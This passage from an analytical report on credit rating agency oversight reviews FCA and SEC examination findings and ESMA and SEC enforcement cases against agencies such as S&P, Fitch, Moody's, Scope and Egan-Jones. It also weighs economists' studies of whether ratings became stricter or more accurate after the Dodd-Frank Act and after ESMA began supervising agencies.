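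The FCA also found several weaknesses:

- Some people took part in committees although the agency's own policies made them ineligible.
- Committees discussed credit risk in detail but said little about whether the recommended rating complied with the methodology.
- Members who joined remotely tended to say less and rarely challenged the recommendation.
- Agencies were slow to discover errors in models or in how analysts had applied a methodology.
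- Some committee chairs had discussed a rating with the issuer before the meeting.

Committee members probably behave better than usual when they know a regulator is watching. If they still say little about the methodology, they may say even less otherwise. An examiner who only reads the file might miss this, because the minutes could record that the committee applied the right methodology even if nobody had discussed it.

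The FCA's next review, *Credit rating agencies multi-firm review* (2026), covered surveillance, methodologies and internal controls. The FCA expects the controls on an annual review to be at least as strong as those on a new rating. Some agencies did not recognize that the annual review should be as thorough as the first assessment, according to FIN.'s *FCA publishes credit rating agency review*. Some also did not report or escalate errors below a set threshold, which may have hidden how many they made.

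The most important finding for independence was that some agencies' compliance departments lacked properly independent reporting lines, and some monitored commercial interests and conflicts procedurally, without examining the substance, according to A&O Shearman's *UK FCA findings on credit rating agencies multi-firm review* (2026). For instance, a compliance officer might check that every analyst had signed a conflicts declaration, but never check whether the largest clients received unusually generous ratings. Examiners who rely heavily on that officer's records may miss those ratings too.

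Because the FCA works under different rules and uses different methods, its findings make it less likely that the recurring faults are a product of how the SEC defines a finding. But the two bodies supervise some of the same groups, including Moody's, so the FCA's evidence is not fully independent. The FCA also does not name agencies, and it describes how common a fault is with words such as "some" and "most". Its reviews therefore cannot show whether British agencies are improving either.

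### Why the number of findings does not show a trend

The SEC changed what it counted between its 2020 report and its report on the 2024 cycle, so the totals are not directly comparable. If each agency's fault is counted separately, the first report contains 49 findings and the second contains 25.

In 2020 an essential finding was any staff finding that came with a recommendation in the letter to the agency. The later definition is narrower, covering only apparent breaches and excluding minor clerical errors. In one 2020 finding, an agency had received a prohibited gift and had not told the sender that it broke the agency's policy. It is unclear whether the staff would have counted this as an essential finding under the later definition.

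The total for 2020 also includes some double counting. One finding lists nine weaknesses in a smaller agency's controls, and several of them closely match other findings in the same report, such as missing documents and the lack of a business continuity plan. A few bad agencies can therefore account for much of the total. The SEC grouped its findings by subject that year, so readers cannot tell how many each agency had.

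The number of material deficiencies is also hard to compare across years. The 2020 report does not classify any finding as material, because the SEC had not decided whether any of them qualified. Under the later practice, the SEC might well have classified the finding about the agency that split its client's bill as material, and would then have had to publish the agency's reply.

Changes in the rules matter over longer periods. In June 2015, new SEC rules took effect on how agencies develop methodologies, disclose errors and train analysts, and the SEC also amended its rules on prohibited conflicts and public disclosures. Seven of the 25 findings in the 2024 cycle rest at least partly on these new or amended rules, including the finding about the senior employee with a sales role. An examiner in 2011 might have criticized the same conduct, but would have had to rely on a different rule.

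The examiners' priorities change as well. The SEC's *2019 Summary Report of Commission Staff's Examinations* (2020) lists municipal bonds, securities backed by corporate loans, and companies with the lowest investment-grade rating among that year's priorities. In 2020 the staff added the pandemic and conflicts between marketing and analysis. In the 2024 cycle they focused on share ownership, among other subjects, and two of the findings at one large agency concerned it. Those findings may mean that the problem had grown, or only that examiners had looked harder for it.

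A simple formula shows why this makes trends so hard to read:

Findings = breaches × share of breaches that examiners catch

If agencies commit 200 breaches and examiners catch 10% of them, there will be 20 findings. If agencies then cut their breaches to 100 and examiners catch 20%, there will still be 20. The SEC publishes only the number of findings, so readers cannot work out how many breaches there were.

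The SEC also does not publish a rate of breaches per rating. It describes frequency with words such as "several" and "numerous", and does not say how many files its staff read. Readers therefore cannot tell whether five late reviews came from a sample of 50, which would be a serious problem, or 5,000, which would be a minor one. Even if the SEC published its sample sizes, the rate would be misleading, because examiners choose files where they expect trouble.

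Examiners could solve this by also reading a small random sample of files at each agency every year and applying the same tests each time. If they found no breach in a sample of 300 files, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the agency's files contained a breach they could detect. The sample would not have to be bigger for a bigger agency, even for S&P with its million ratings.

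With a random sample and a few other facts, outsiders could begin to separate the three main explanations for why faults recur:

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Examiners have become better at finding breaches | Breaches come to light sooner after they begin, while the rate in random samples stays level or falls |
| New rules have created new kinds of breach | Findings under unchanged rules fall, while findings under new rules replace them |
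| Agencies have failed to improve | The rate under unchanged rules stays level, and the same agencies repeat faults after the SEC has accepted their remedies |

The SEC would need to publish when each breach began as well as when it was found. The five-year error at the medium agency appears in the results for the 2024 cycle, but it began in about 2018. If examiners uncover many old errors in one year, the agencies will seem to be getting worse even if their controls are improving. It would also help to know whether an examiner, an informant or the agency itself discovered each breach.

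The SEC could show whether agencies repeat their faults by giving each agency a permanent code instead of a new random number every year. The SEC said in 2012 that it withheld names to respect due process, which a code would partly protect. But there are only three large agencies, and if a newspaper or a court case linked one of them to a finding, readers could identify it in every other report. Permanent codes would therefore probably reveal the large agencies' names eventually.

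## What the enforcement cases show

Enforcement cases are much rarer than the SEC's anonymous examination findings but reveal much more, because a regulator that sanctions a rating agency names it and sets out the facts. Between 2014 and July 2026, ESMA sanctioned registered agencies eleven times and fined them €17,998,000 in total. Most of those cases concerned shareholders, internal controls, disclosures or data. The clearest evidence that commercial pressure affected the ratings comes from two American cases, against S&P in 2015 and Egan-Jones in 2022.

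### ESMA's cases

The table combines the sanctions on ESMA's public list with the fine on Moody's Germany that ESMA announced in July 2026. It leaves out five banks that issued ratings without being registered.

| Year | Agency | Breach | Fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | S&P | Organisational failings when it wrongly suggested a downgrade of France | None |
| 2015 | DBRS | Inadequate procedures, compliance function and records | €30,000 |
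| 2016 | Fitch | Disclosing government ratings before publication, and not giving Slovenia 12 hours to respond to a downgrade | €1,380,000 |
| 2017 | Moody's | Faults in presenting ratings and disclosing methodologies | €1,240,000 |
| 2019 | Fitch | Conflicts of interest involving a large shareholder | €5,132,500 |
| 2020 | Scope | Unsystematic use of its covered-bond methodology | €640,000 |
| 2021 | Moody's | Conflicts of interest involving large shareholders | €3,703,000 |
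| 2023 | S&P | Publishing ratings before the securities were issued and announced | €1,110,000 |
| 2024 | Scope | Conflicts of interest, weak controls and ancillary services | €2,197,500 |
| 2025 | Modefinance | Using ESMA's name in a way that suggested approval | €420,000 |
| 2026 | Moody's Germany | Unreliable data sent to ESMA | €2,145,000 |

Moody's and Fitch paid about three quarters of the total. By June 2025 ESMA had taken 20 enforcement actions across all the industries it supervises, according to *ESMA's enforcement powers* (Zelenko, 2025), a presentation by its head of enforcement. Ten of them, about one a year, were against registered rating agencies.

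The size of a fine is a poor guide to how much a breach endangered ratings. DBRS paid €30,000 for lacking adequate procedures, an effective compliance function and proper records, while Modefinance paid 14 times as much for misusing ESMA's name. ESMA has to use the EU's formula to set fines.

The fines on large agencies have also been small compared with their revenue. For Moody's Germany, the legal cap of 20% of turnover was at least €37 million, and its fine was about 6% of that. Fitch's 2019 fine, the largest so far, would have reached the cap only if the three Fitch companies involved had a combined turnover below €26 million. That is very unlikely, because Fitch is one of the three largest agencies and a single Moody's subsidiary has about seven times that turnover.

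Over twelve years, ESMA fined Moody's, S&P and Fitch a total of €14.7 million, roughly 0.3% of their combined worldwide revenue in 2007 alone. For an agency with an annual turnover of €20 million, however, a fine as large as Scope's second would be 11% of that turnover.

### Shareholders at Fitch and Moody's

ESMA's two largest fines concerned conflicts of interest involving the agencies' shareholders. EU rules apply when a shareholder in an agency also has an interest in a company the agency rates, such as a seat on that company's board. If the shareholder holds 5% or more of the agency's shares, the agency must disclose the conflict. At 10%, the agency may not issue new ratings of that company and must immediately consider whether to withdraw or redo the existing ones.

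One person indirectly owned 20% of Fitch's British, French and Spanish companies between June 2013 and April 2018, according to Agence Europe's *ESMA imposes a fine of more than €5 million*. The same person sat on the boards of three organisations that Fitch rated. Fitch issued new ratings despite this conflict of interest, did not promptly reconsider its existing ones, and did not disclose the conflict. ESMA also found that Fitch lacked adequate procedures and controls to prevent this.

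Two years later ESMA fined five Moody's companies for a similar fault. Moody's UK paid €2,735,000 because it had issued new ratings in breach of the 10% rule, failed to disclose conflicts properly under the 5% rule, and lacked adequate procedures and controls. The French, German, Italian and Spanish companies had broken only the disclosure rule and paid €968,000 between them.

ESMA did not find that either agency had raised a rating to please a shareholder. The rule is still reasonable, since an analyst may hesitate to downgrade a company whose director owns a fifth of the agency. But this conflict would exist just as much if investors, rather than issuers, paid for ratings. It is also unusually easy to prove, because a supervisor can compare a list of shareholders with the boards of rated companies. ESMA's largest fines may therefore depend more on how easily a conflict can be proved from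 documents than on how much it distorts ratings.

Fitch's earlier fine, in 2016, also involved an owner. Senior analysts had shared information about upcoming rating actions with executives at Fitch's parent company, Fimalac. WatersTechnology's *ESMA Fines Fitch for Ratings Rules Breaches* reports nine such email exchanges between December 2010 and June 2012. An owner who learns of a downgrade early could trade on it or press the analysts to reconsider.

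### Scope and the Nordic banks: two appeals

Scope's first fine is the only one on ESMA's list that is mainly about how an agency applied a methodology. In 2015 Scope introduced a new methodology for covered bonds, which banks issue against a pool of their own loans. ESMA found that Scope had not applied the methodology systematically and had broken the rules in how it revised it, and fined the agency €640,000 in June 2020.

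The methodology itself does not seem to have been the problem. Scope had adopted it before many of its European competitors, and by 2020 the market considered it standard, according to GlobalCapital's *Esma fines Scope Ratings over inconsistency*. An agency can thus be fined for applying a good methodology inconsistently, while a rival breaks no rule by using a worse one as long as it does so consistently. Consistency still matters for independence, because analysts who may relax a methodology for some banks and not others have room to favour a client.

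Scope appealed to the Joint Board of Appeal, which dismissed the appeal in December 2020. In 2024 ESMA fined Scope another €2,197,500, this time for breaches involving conflicts of interest, internal controls and ancillary services (those an agency sells besides ratings). According to Finance Magnates' *EU Regulators Impose 970 Sanctions Worth €71 Million in 2024 Enforcement Push*, ESMA described "structural failures and specific breaches" of the rules that keep agencies independent of the companies they rate.

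In July 2018 ESMA fined five banks a total of €2.475 million for issuing credit ratings without its approval (GlobalCapital, *ESMA fines Scandi banks for 'shadow ratings'*). Four of them, Handelsbanken, Nordea, SEB and Swedbank, won their appeals in February 2019, when the Board of Appeal found that they had not broken the rules negligently (GlobalCapital, *Esma cancels 'shadow ratings' fine for Nordic banks*). ESMA therefore had to drop their fines, which came to €1.98 million, but it issued public notices because the banks had still broken the rules.

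The fifth bank, Danske, remains on ESMA's list with a fine of €495,000 and no record of an appeal. It apparently paid the fine, while the other four banks received only some bad publicity for the same conduct.

These two outcomes suggest that the Board of Appeal tests ESMA's reasoning. They also show that the question of negligence can strongly affect the result. The banks could argue that they had not realised their research counted as credit ratings. Scope had a weaker claim to ignorance because it was a registered agency applying a methodology it had written itself.

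### How S&P changed its method to win business

In January 2015 the SEC settled three cases against S&P, its first against a major rating agency. The most serious case involved conduit/fusion commercial mortgage-backed securities, which pool at least 20 property loans to unrelated borrowers in different places.

Much of an agency's analysis of these securities depends on the debt service coverage ratio, a property's income divided by the payments on its loan. The agency has some choice over which payments to assume. If a property earns $1.2 million a year, the ratio is 1.0 when the agency assumes annual payments of $1.2 million and 1.2 when it assumes $1 million. The lower assumption makes the same loan look safer, so the senior slices need less protection against losses to be rated AAA.

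In 2011 S&P told investors that it was calculating the ratio one way when it was using another. It used the undisclosed method to rate six deals and issue preliminary ratings on two more. The SEC (2015) accused S&P of "loosening its rating criteria to obtain business" and hiding the change from investors.

S&P received an anonymous complaint about the new calculation in January 2011 but did not investigate it adequately, according to Mondaq's *S&P Receives a One Year Suspension for MBS Ratings Misconduct*. Later that year, according to the law firm Orrick, S&P had to withdraw a rating on a $1.5 billion bond, and by the end of 2011 it was shut out of the market for rating such deals.

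After losing business and its reputation in one market, S&P tried to return in 2012 by publishing new criteria. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2015) found misconduct in both the criteria and the accompanying research. S&P had described parts of the criteria inaccurately, and it later agreed to retract a misleading article. S&P misled investors again while trying to win back its reputation, which counts against the agencies' argument that reputation keeps them honest.

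The third case concerned weak internal controls over changes to how S&P monitored residential mortgage securities. The settlements came to $77 million:

| Settlement | Amount |
|---|---|
| SEC, undisclosed change of method in 2011 | $42 million |
| SEC, 2012 criteria and research | $15 million |
| SEC, monitoring of residential mortgage securities | Just over $1 million |
| New York attorney general | $12 million |
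| Massachusetts attorney general | $7 million |

NYU's *Standard & Poor's Ratings Services* divides the $42 million into a $35 million penalty, $6.2 million in disgorgement (the repayment of improper gains), and $0.8 million in interest. If S&P gained only the $6.2 million, a 15% chance of being caught would have been enough to make the breach unprofitable. But S&P probably also hoped to keep its place in the market, which could have been worth much more than the profit on a few deals.

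S&P also agreed not to rate new conduit/fusion deals for a year, though it could keep monitoring those it had already rated. The SEC made the threat of suspension credible against a very large agency by limiting the suspension to a single market.

The law bars the SEC from regulating methodologies, so the SEC could not punish S&P just for using a looser one. Its case depended on the difference between the method S&P disclosed and the one it used. If S&P had accurately disclosed the looser method, the SEC would have had a much weaker case, even if S&P had adopted that method for the same commercial reason.

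### How Egan-Jones raised a client's rating

In 2014 the SEC adopted a more direct rule under the Dodd-Frank Act. It bars anyone who takes part in sales, or is influenced by sales considerations, from helping to determine a rating. The SEC's *In the Matter of Egan-Jones Ratings Company and Sean Egan* (2022) applies this rule to the agency's founder and sole owner. Egan and his firm settled without admitting or denying the findings.

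In July 2019 a client asked Egan-Jones to rate a property transaction. Such ratings usually took about five days. An employee forgot to pass on the request, and on 31 July the client demanded the rating by 5pm and threatened to take its business elsewhere. Egan told the employee that the client was important and that he was worried about losing it. He then phoned the client and promised to deliver the rating that day.

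The committee met at about 4:30pm, with Egan and a senior analyst as its voting members. The analyst presenting the case recommended BBB+. The senior analyst abstained because the firm lacked information she considered essential. At about 5:17pm, Egan became chair and another analyst replaced the senior analyst. Four minutes later, Egan and the replacement approved the BBB+.

The client was unhappy with the rating. Egan-Jones had recently rated a similar transaction two notches higher, and the client suggested that the analyst had "missed something". The firm's policy required clients to support their objections in writing, but this client provided no written support and Egan-Jones did not ask for any. Egan told the presenting analyst to develop a new rating tool. A third committee, made up of Egan and yet another analyst, met on 12 August. The presenting analyst recommended BBB+ again, but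 the committee used the new tool and voted for A-, one notch higher.

The firm's compliance officer learned more than a month later that different people had voted on the client's appeal. The officer warned that this might look like "shuffling people around for a higher rating".

Egan committed the breach by helping to determine the rating while he was trying to keep the client, and the SEC considers the ban on this absolute. The case is therefore good evidence about independence. It provides almost no evidence about accuracy, because the SEC did not have to decide whether A- was too high. The similar transaction might even have justified that rating.

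The case closely matches a finding in the SEC's 2020 examination report that an unnamed smaller agency raised a rating after a client complained. If both describe the same rating, as seems likely, examiners found the problem within about a year, but investors did not learn which agency was responsible until June 2022.

Egan-Jones had also broken the 10% limit on revenue from a single client, because one client provided 13.9% of its net revenue in 2017. The firm recorded a possible refund of $538,000, exactly the amount above the limit, but the SEC found that it had no reasonable basis for expecting to pay it. Judging from these figures, the firm's net revenue that year was only about $12 million to $14 million, so losing this client would have hurt. Egan-Jones issued at least 39 new ratings for the client between January and May 2018.

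### The 10% rule and its exceptions

In December 2025 Egan-Jones asked the SEC to exempt it from the 10% rule. An insurance company had requested many more ratings before the end of the year, which would take Egan-Jones over the limit. The SEC (2026) refused in March. It pointed out that Egan-Jones had been subject to the rule since 2007 and had already violated it, and that most of its ratings for such clients were private, which shields them from outside criticism.

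The SEC had been more flexible with other agencies. It exempted KBRA in 2011 and Morningstar in 2012, and extended both exemptions twice. Both agencies were trying to compete with the large ones in commercial mortgage securities. A few banks arranged most of those deals, so a new agency could hardly avoid depending on one of them. The SEC decided that more competition was worth the risk, which was somewhat reduced because the agencies published those ratings and other agencies often rated the same deals.

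A strict limit on dependence therefore makes it harder for new agencies to enter a concentrated market. Waiving the limit helps them enter, but leaves them relying on the kind of client they have the most reason not to offend.

### What the regulators punished

The table sorts the cases by how close the breach came to the rating decision. Some cases fit more than one category, and the SEC column gives only the main examples.

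| Type of breach | ESMA cases | ESMA fines | SEC examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial influence on a rating or criteria | None | None | S&P 2015, Egan-Jones 2022 |
| Poor control or disclosure of conflicts | Fitch 2019, Moody's 2021, Scope 2024 | €11,033,000 (61%) | Egan-Jones 2022 |
| Departure from methodology | Scope 2020 | €640,000 (4%) | S&P 2015 |
| Other failures of disclosure, records, confidentiality or data | S&P 2014 and 2023, DBRS 2015, Fitch 2016, Moody's 2017 and 2026, Modefinance 2025 | €6,325,000 (35%) | Egan-Jones 2013, six agencies 2024 |

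ESMA's list contains no case in which a client obtained a better rating by applying pressure. Such favours may be rare in Europe, or ESMA may have trouble proving them. The evidence in both American cases was unusually good. The SEC could compare S&P's published method with the one S&P actually used, and Egan-Jones's client made its threats by email, which left examiners much more to find than phone calls would have.

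In September 2024 the SEC issued orders on the same day against A.M. Best, Demotech, Fitch, HR Ratings, Moody's and S&P for record-keeping failures. These failures don't show that anyone influenced a rating, but they matter more than they may seem to because the missing records may have held the only evidence if someone did.

### How breaches came to light

Regulators often announce a breach and a fine without explaining how they found the breach. Where the means of discovery is known, no single method accounts for most cases. An ESMA investigation of rating agencies in 2013 uncovered Fitch's emails to its parent. S&P received an anonymous complaint about its method. At Egan-Jones, the compliance officer noticed the change of committee, and SEC examiners probably found the case too. ESMA and Moody's each found some of the errors in the data Moody's Germany reported.

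In both the S&P and Egan-Jones cases, internal warnings failed to stop the misconduct. S&P did not properly investigate the complaint, and the compliance officer at Egan-Jones learned of the rating only after the firm had issued it. Examiners may therefore find useful leads in complaints and compliance records, even if they rarely find fault with how agencies handle complaints.

Punishment has usually taken years, as five cases show:

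| Case | When the breach occurred | Sanction | Time from end of breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitch's emails to its parent | December 2010 to June 2012 | July 2016 | About 4 years |
| Moody's undisclosed methodology | June 2011 to December 2013 | June 2017 | About 3½ years |
| S&P's undisclosed change of method | 2011 | January 2015 | At least 3 years |
| Fitch's shareholder | June 2013 to April 2018 | March 2019 | 11 months |
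| Egan-Jones's rating increase | July and August 2019 | June 2022 | Almost 3 years |

Moody's had not disclosed the methodology for 19 ratings, according to WatersTechnology's *ESMA Fines Moody's €1.24M for Credit Ratings Breaches*. Investors could have used the methodology when Moody's issued the ratings, but it was of little use to them by 2017. The Fitch shareholder case moved faster once the conflict ended, but by then the conflict had lasted almost five years.

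### Agencies that offended again

Many agencies have faced sanctions more than once. The table combines ESMA's cases with the orders in the SEC's *NRSRO Orders and Notices*.

| Agency | ESMA | SEC |
|---|---|---|
| Moody's | 2017, 2021, 2026 | 2018, 2024 |
| S&P | 2014, 2023 | 2015, 2022, 2024 |
| Fitch | 2016, 2019 | 2024 |
| DBRS | 2015 | 2015, 2021, 2023 |
| KBRA | – | 2010 (as LACE Financial), 2020, 2023 |
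| Egan-Jones | – | 2013, 2022 |
| Scope | 2020, 2024 | – |
| Modefinance | 2025 | – |
| A.M. Best, Demotech, HR Ratings | – | 2024 |

Of the ten agencies the SEC examined in 2024, only Japan Credit Rating Agency has never faced such an order. Seven agencies in the table have faced action from the same regulator in at least two different years.

These figures may make the agencies look worse than they are. Moody's and S&P issue far more ratings than a small agency, so they have more opportunities to break a rule. Regulators have also added rules and examined agencies more closely. Most of the repeat cases at ESMA involved a different breach each time. For example, Scope's first fine concerned a methodology, and its second mainly concerned conflicts and controls. Fines may have fixed specific problems without making the agencies more careful in general.

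Egan-Jones is a clearer case of repeat offending. In 2013 it settled charges that it had falsely told the SEC it had been rating asset-backed and government securities since 1995 (SEC's *Egan-Jones and Founder Sean Egan Agree to 18-Month Bars*, 2013). The SEC revoked its registration for those two classes and ordered it not to violate conflict-of-interest rules again. In its 2022 order, the SEC found that Egan-Jones had violated the 2013 order. The firm had also rated two asset-backed and two municipal securities without prominently disclosing that it was not registered to do so.

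The firm's history counted against it when it applied to regain the two classes. The SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of Egan-Jones Ratings Company* (2026) questioned when the firm had begun rating such securities, a subject on which it had previously misled the SEC, and whether the investors' certificates supporting the application were valid. The SEC also cited findings from its annual examinations of the firm as a reason to doubt its resources, and it declined the application in August. Examination findings can therefore help keep an agency out of new business even when they do not lead to a fine.

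The SEC can also act against individuals, which may deter a manager more than a fine that the company pays years later. The orders on its list name five people, including Sean Egan, whom it temporarily barred in 2013 from working with agencies registered in the two classes. Every sanction on ESMA's list is against a company.

The SEC's list, last updated in January 2026, contains no 2025 order against a rating agency. That alone means little, since it also has none from 2011, 2014, 2017 or 2019. But the SEC brought 22% fewer enforcement actions of all kinds in its latest fiscal year than in the one before, according to Law360's *SEC Reports Continued Decline In Enforcement Actions*. Its credit ratings office has also lost nearly a quarter of its staff. If agencies conclude that examiners are less likely to refer a case, or that the SEC is less likely to pursue it, they will have less reason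 to follow examiners' recommendations.

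## Statistical studies of ratings before and after the reforms

Economists have compared thousands of ratings from before and after the reforms. They mostly agree that agencies became stricter, giving lower ratings than before to companies and banks of similar financial strength, but they disagree about whether the stricter ratings were better. None of the studies below separates the effect of inspection from the effects of lawsuits, damaged reputations and the economic recovery.

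### US corporate bonds after the Dodd-Frank Act

Dimitrov and colleagues collected 26,625 rating announcements on US corporate bonds between January 2006 and May 2012, including new ratings, upgrades, downgrades and confirmations. About 70% date from before July 2010, when the Dodd-Frank Act became law. The researchers left out financial companies and estimated how ratings had changed for companies with similar debts, size, earnings and share price volatility.

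On this basis, the odds of a speculative-grade rating were 1.19 times as high after the act as before it, and the odds of a false warning were 1.84 times as high. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Before the act, 44.8% of the ratings were false warnings, so the odds were 0.448 / 0.552, or 0.81. Multiplying by 1.84 gives odds of 1.49, or a probability of about 60%. The share of ratings that were false warnings therefore rose by about a third, not by 84%.

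The actual share of false warnings fell from 44.8% to 39.2%, and the average rating rose from about BB+ to BBB-, while companies were recovering from the recession. Dimitrov and colleagues found that ratings rose by less than the recovery in company finances would normally justify. Their result depends on how well their model predicts the rating a company should have had.

The two results also overlap, because the number of false warnings is mostly a count of speculative-grade ratings. No investment-grade bond in the sample defaulted within a year of its rating, and few speculative-grade bonds did, so almost every speculative-grade rating counted as a false warning. The authors got similar results when they allowed two years for a default and when they counted only ratings of B+ or lower, but most low-rated bonds also survive two years. They decided against comparing ratings with statistical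 estimates of default risk because nobody knows the correct default probability for each grade.

Market reactions are a more independent test. If investors learn something new from a downgrade, the bond's price should fall. The average fall was 1.023% before the act and 0.654% after it. The average fall in the company's share price shrank from 2.461% to 1.248%, though the evidence for this change was weaker. Reactions to upgrades did not clearly change.

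The median bond reaction hardly changed, from a fall of 0.251% to one of 0.246%, so the lower average came from fewer very large falls. The years before the act include the financial crisis, when large falls were more likely whatever the agencies did. But the median share price reaction shrank from 0.98% to 0.38%.

Downgrades also became smaller, averaging 1.41 notches before the act and 1.17 after. If price falls are proportional to the size of the downgrade, bonds lost 0.73% per notch before the act and 0.56% after, a decline of 23%. The unadjusted decline is 36%, so smaller downgrades could explain about a third of it.

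### The comparison by Fitch's market share

Dimitrov and colleagues attributed these changes to agencies' concern for their reputations. To test this, they compared industries by Fitch's share of the rating business. Moody's and S&P had more reason to protect their reputations where that share was small, and earlier research had found that they rated more generously where it was large.

The table compares the one-fourth of the sample with the lowest Fitch share to the rest. The columns for these two groups include only ratings by Moody's and S&P.

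| Outcome after Dodd-Frank | All industries | Lowest Fitch share | Other industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of a speculative-grade rating | 1.19 times | 2.27 times | No significant change |
| Odds of a false warning | 1.84 times | 8.21 times | 1.35 times |
| Average bond price fall after a downgrade | From 1.023% to 0.654% | From 1.485% to 0.402% | From 0.869% to 0.904% |
| Average share price fall after a downgrade | From 2.461% to 1.248% | From 3.890% to 0.914% | From 2.138% to 1.472% |

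Nearly all of the change in bond reactions occurred where Fitch was weak. This pattern is the study's best evidence for the reputation hypothesis, because a general loss of interest in ratings would not obviously produce it.

The comparison rests on few industries, though. The study sorted companies into 11 industries, so the group with the lowest Fitch share probably contained only about three in any year. Fitch's share was lowest in consumer durables in 2006, at 28%, and in business equipment in 2012. An event that affected one of these industries could easily look like an effect of reputation. The study's margins of error allow for repeated ratings of the same company but not for events that affect a whole industry, so the results are probably less certain than they appear.

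The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Multiplying the odds of a false warning by 8.21 would raise an average company's chance of receiving one from about 45% to 87%. A change in legal liability is unlikely to have caused such a large increase alone.

Other economists have also questioned whether Fitch's share measures concern for reputation. According to Jones and colleagues, these economists argued that unobserved differences between industries explain the link between Fitch's share and generous ratings, and that the link disappears among unregulated industries.

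### Evidence that US ratings improved

deHaan studied ratings of non-financial companies in much the same years and found that they had become no worse, and by some measures better. He compared the period from 2004 to June 2007 with the crisis and with the period from July 2009 to 2013.

The clearest result in deHaan's study is that ratings became significantly better at ranking companies by risk, both during and after the crisis. He measured this with a cumulative accuracy profile, which orders bonds from lowest to highest rating and shows what share of defaults occurred near the bottom. If 20 of 1,000 bonds default and 16 of those are among the 100 with the lowest ratings, the lowest tenth contains 80% of the defaults. Ratings assigned at random would put about 10% there.

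An agency can rank companies better while rating them all too low. Lowering every rating by one notch changes neither the order of the bonds nor the accuracy profile. deHaan's main result is therefore compatible with the finding that agencies became stricter, and he also found lower ratings after the crisis.

The two studies conflict over false warnings. deHaan measured how often ratings were wrong in either direction, how stable they were, and how early agencies lowered them before a default. He found either improvement or no change. One possible reason for the conflict is that deHaan compared the later ratings with those from before the crisis, whereas the "before" period in the study by Dimitrov and colleagues includes the crisis.

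deHaan agrees that the market paid less attention to ratings, but gives a different reason. After the crisis, interest rates on company loans depended less on the borrower's rating, and fewer loan contracts tied the interest rate to it. He argues that the agencies' failures on mortgage securities had damaged trust in all their ratings, including sound ones. Lenders began to use ratings more again in the later part of the period, and they had turned away less from Fitch, which had attracted less of the blame. Both facts fit his explanation, though he accepts that the crisis may have changed lenders' attitude to risk instead.

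If deHaan is right, weaker market reactions do not show that downgrades had become less accurate, because investors who distrust an agency will ignore its downgrades whether or not they are accurate.

Later research on US ratings is also fairly positive. Ahmed, Wang and Xu (2024), in *An empirical analysis of the effects of the Dodd–Frank Act on determinants*, found that company fundamentals explained ratings better after the act, and that ratings predicted defaults better. They attribute at least part of the improvement in predicting defaults to the closer link between ratings and fundamentals. Relying on published figures leaves an analyst less room to favour a client. It also gives an agency a good defence in court, so the closer link could come from caution as much as from a desire to be fair.

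*The Effect of Changes in Legal Liability on Credit Rating Agencies' Reliance* (2022), a working paper, examined how long agencies waited before changing a rating. After Dodd-Frank, agencies waited until a company's accounts had supported an upgrade for more quarters before granting it. The upgrades they granted were less likely to be followed by a reversal or a default. The act had little effect on downgrades.

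Slower upgrades could reconcile much of this evidence, because they would mean that agencies had become both more careful and more conservative. Suppose a company's finances recover enough for an investment-grade rating, but the agency now waits for four good quarters before upgrading it, instead of two. The company stays at BB+ for six more months, and if the agency confirms the rating in that time, the confirmation counts as a false warning. Across many recovering companies, ratings will look too low for the companies' finances, even though each upgrade is more reliable.

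### European banks after ESMA took over

Jones and colleagues came closer to testing supervision, because they mainly compared ratings before and after July 2011, when ESMA became the supervisor. They studied monthly ratings of 758 banks and other financial institutions in 27 EU countries from January 2006 to June 2016. A speculative-grade rating counted as a false warning if the institution did not fail, receive government support or undergo a forced merger within a year.

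| Odds compared with the period before July 2011 | July 2011 to May 2013 | After May 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative-grade rating | 1.36 times | 1.51 times |
| False warning | 1.47 times | 2.00 times |

The second column covers the period after the EU let investors and issuers sue agencies for damages. The effects were larger in that period, as one would expect if agencies were lowering ratings to avoid penalties.

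Jones and colleagues also looked for the reputation effect that appeared in the United States. They compared countries by S&P's market share, because S&P was the smallest of the three large agencies in this market. Ratings fell by about as much where S&P's share was small as where it was large. They concluded that agencies feared regulators more than damage to their reputations.

The estimates for ratings and false warnings are weaker evidence about supervision than they seem, because the model includes a separate control for every combination of country and year. The controls for 2012 absorb everything that was different about that year, including ESMA's supervision, and the same is true of every other full year. Only 2011 contains months both before and after ESMA took over, so the figures of 1.36 and 1.47 come from comparing the first half of 2011 with the second.

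Those six months were a poor period for the test because the euro area's debt crisis was getting worse. The model controlled for each bank's finances with annual accounts, which cannot show that a bank weakened between spring and autumn. Jones and colleagues got similar results when they left out Greece, Ireland, Italy, Portugal and Spain, but banks in other countries had also lent to those countries.

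They also checked whether Dodd-Frank was responsible by adding a control for the period after July 2010. The estimated effect of the European reform on false warnings did not change. This result was almost certain in advance, because the model measures the effect of Dodd-Frank within 2010 and the effect of ESMA within 2011.

Jones and colleagues report consistent results from a version that controls for country but not year. That version uses all ten years, but it cannot separate the effect of ESMA's supervision from that of anything else that affected European banks after 2011.

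A low rating that the one-year test counts as a false warning may still have been justified. A bank can be in serious danger and survive because the economy improves or because central banks lend cheaply to the whole banking system.

### How bank shares reacted

Jones and colleagues examined the share prices of 107 listed institutions in the days around each rating announcement. Before July 2011, negative announcements reduced share prices by an average of 0.597%, after adjusting for overall market movements, but from that month on they caused no fall.

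Negative announcements include both downgrades and warnings of possible downgrades, and the warnings account for most of the change. When an agency put a bank on watch for a downgrade, the bank's shares fell by 1.206% before ESMA took over and rose by 0.721% afterwards. For downgrades issued without such a warning at the same time, the average fall shrank from 0.360% to 0.216%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

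After May 2013, bank share prices rose by an average of 0.686% following negative announcements. Unwarranted warnings by the agencies cannot explain this, because the price should not move if investors think a warning is worthless. Something else was probably raising bank shares. The researchers adjusted for each country's share index, but not for movements in bank shares as a group.

In one of the two tests, reactions to upgrades became stronger by 0.445 percentage points. In the other, positive announcements as a whole had no clear effect before or after July 2011. The only significant increase in that test was in reactions to upgrades that came without earlier warning, and only 24 of these upgrades took place after ESMA took over.

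Alsakka, ap Gwilym and colleagues (2015), in *Market impact under a new regulatory regime*, had earlier used the same dividing line to study bank ratings from 2008 to 2013. They checked whether market reactions had become smaller and less disruptive, as the EU wanted, and found "very mixed evidence", with differences between the three agencies.

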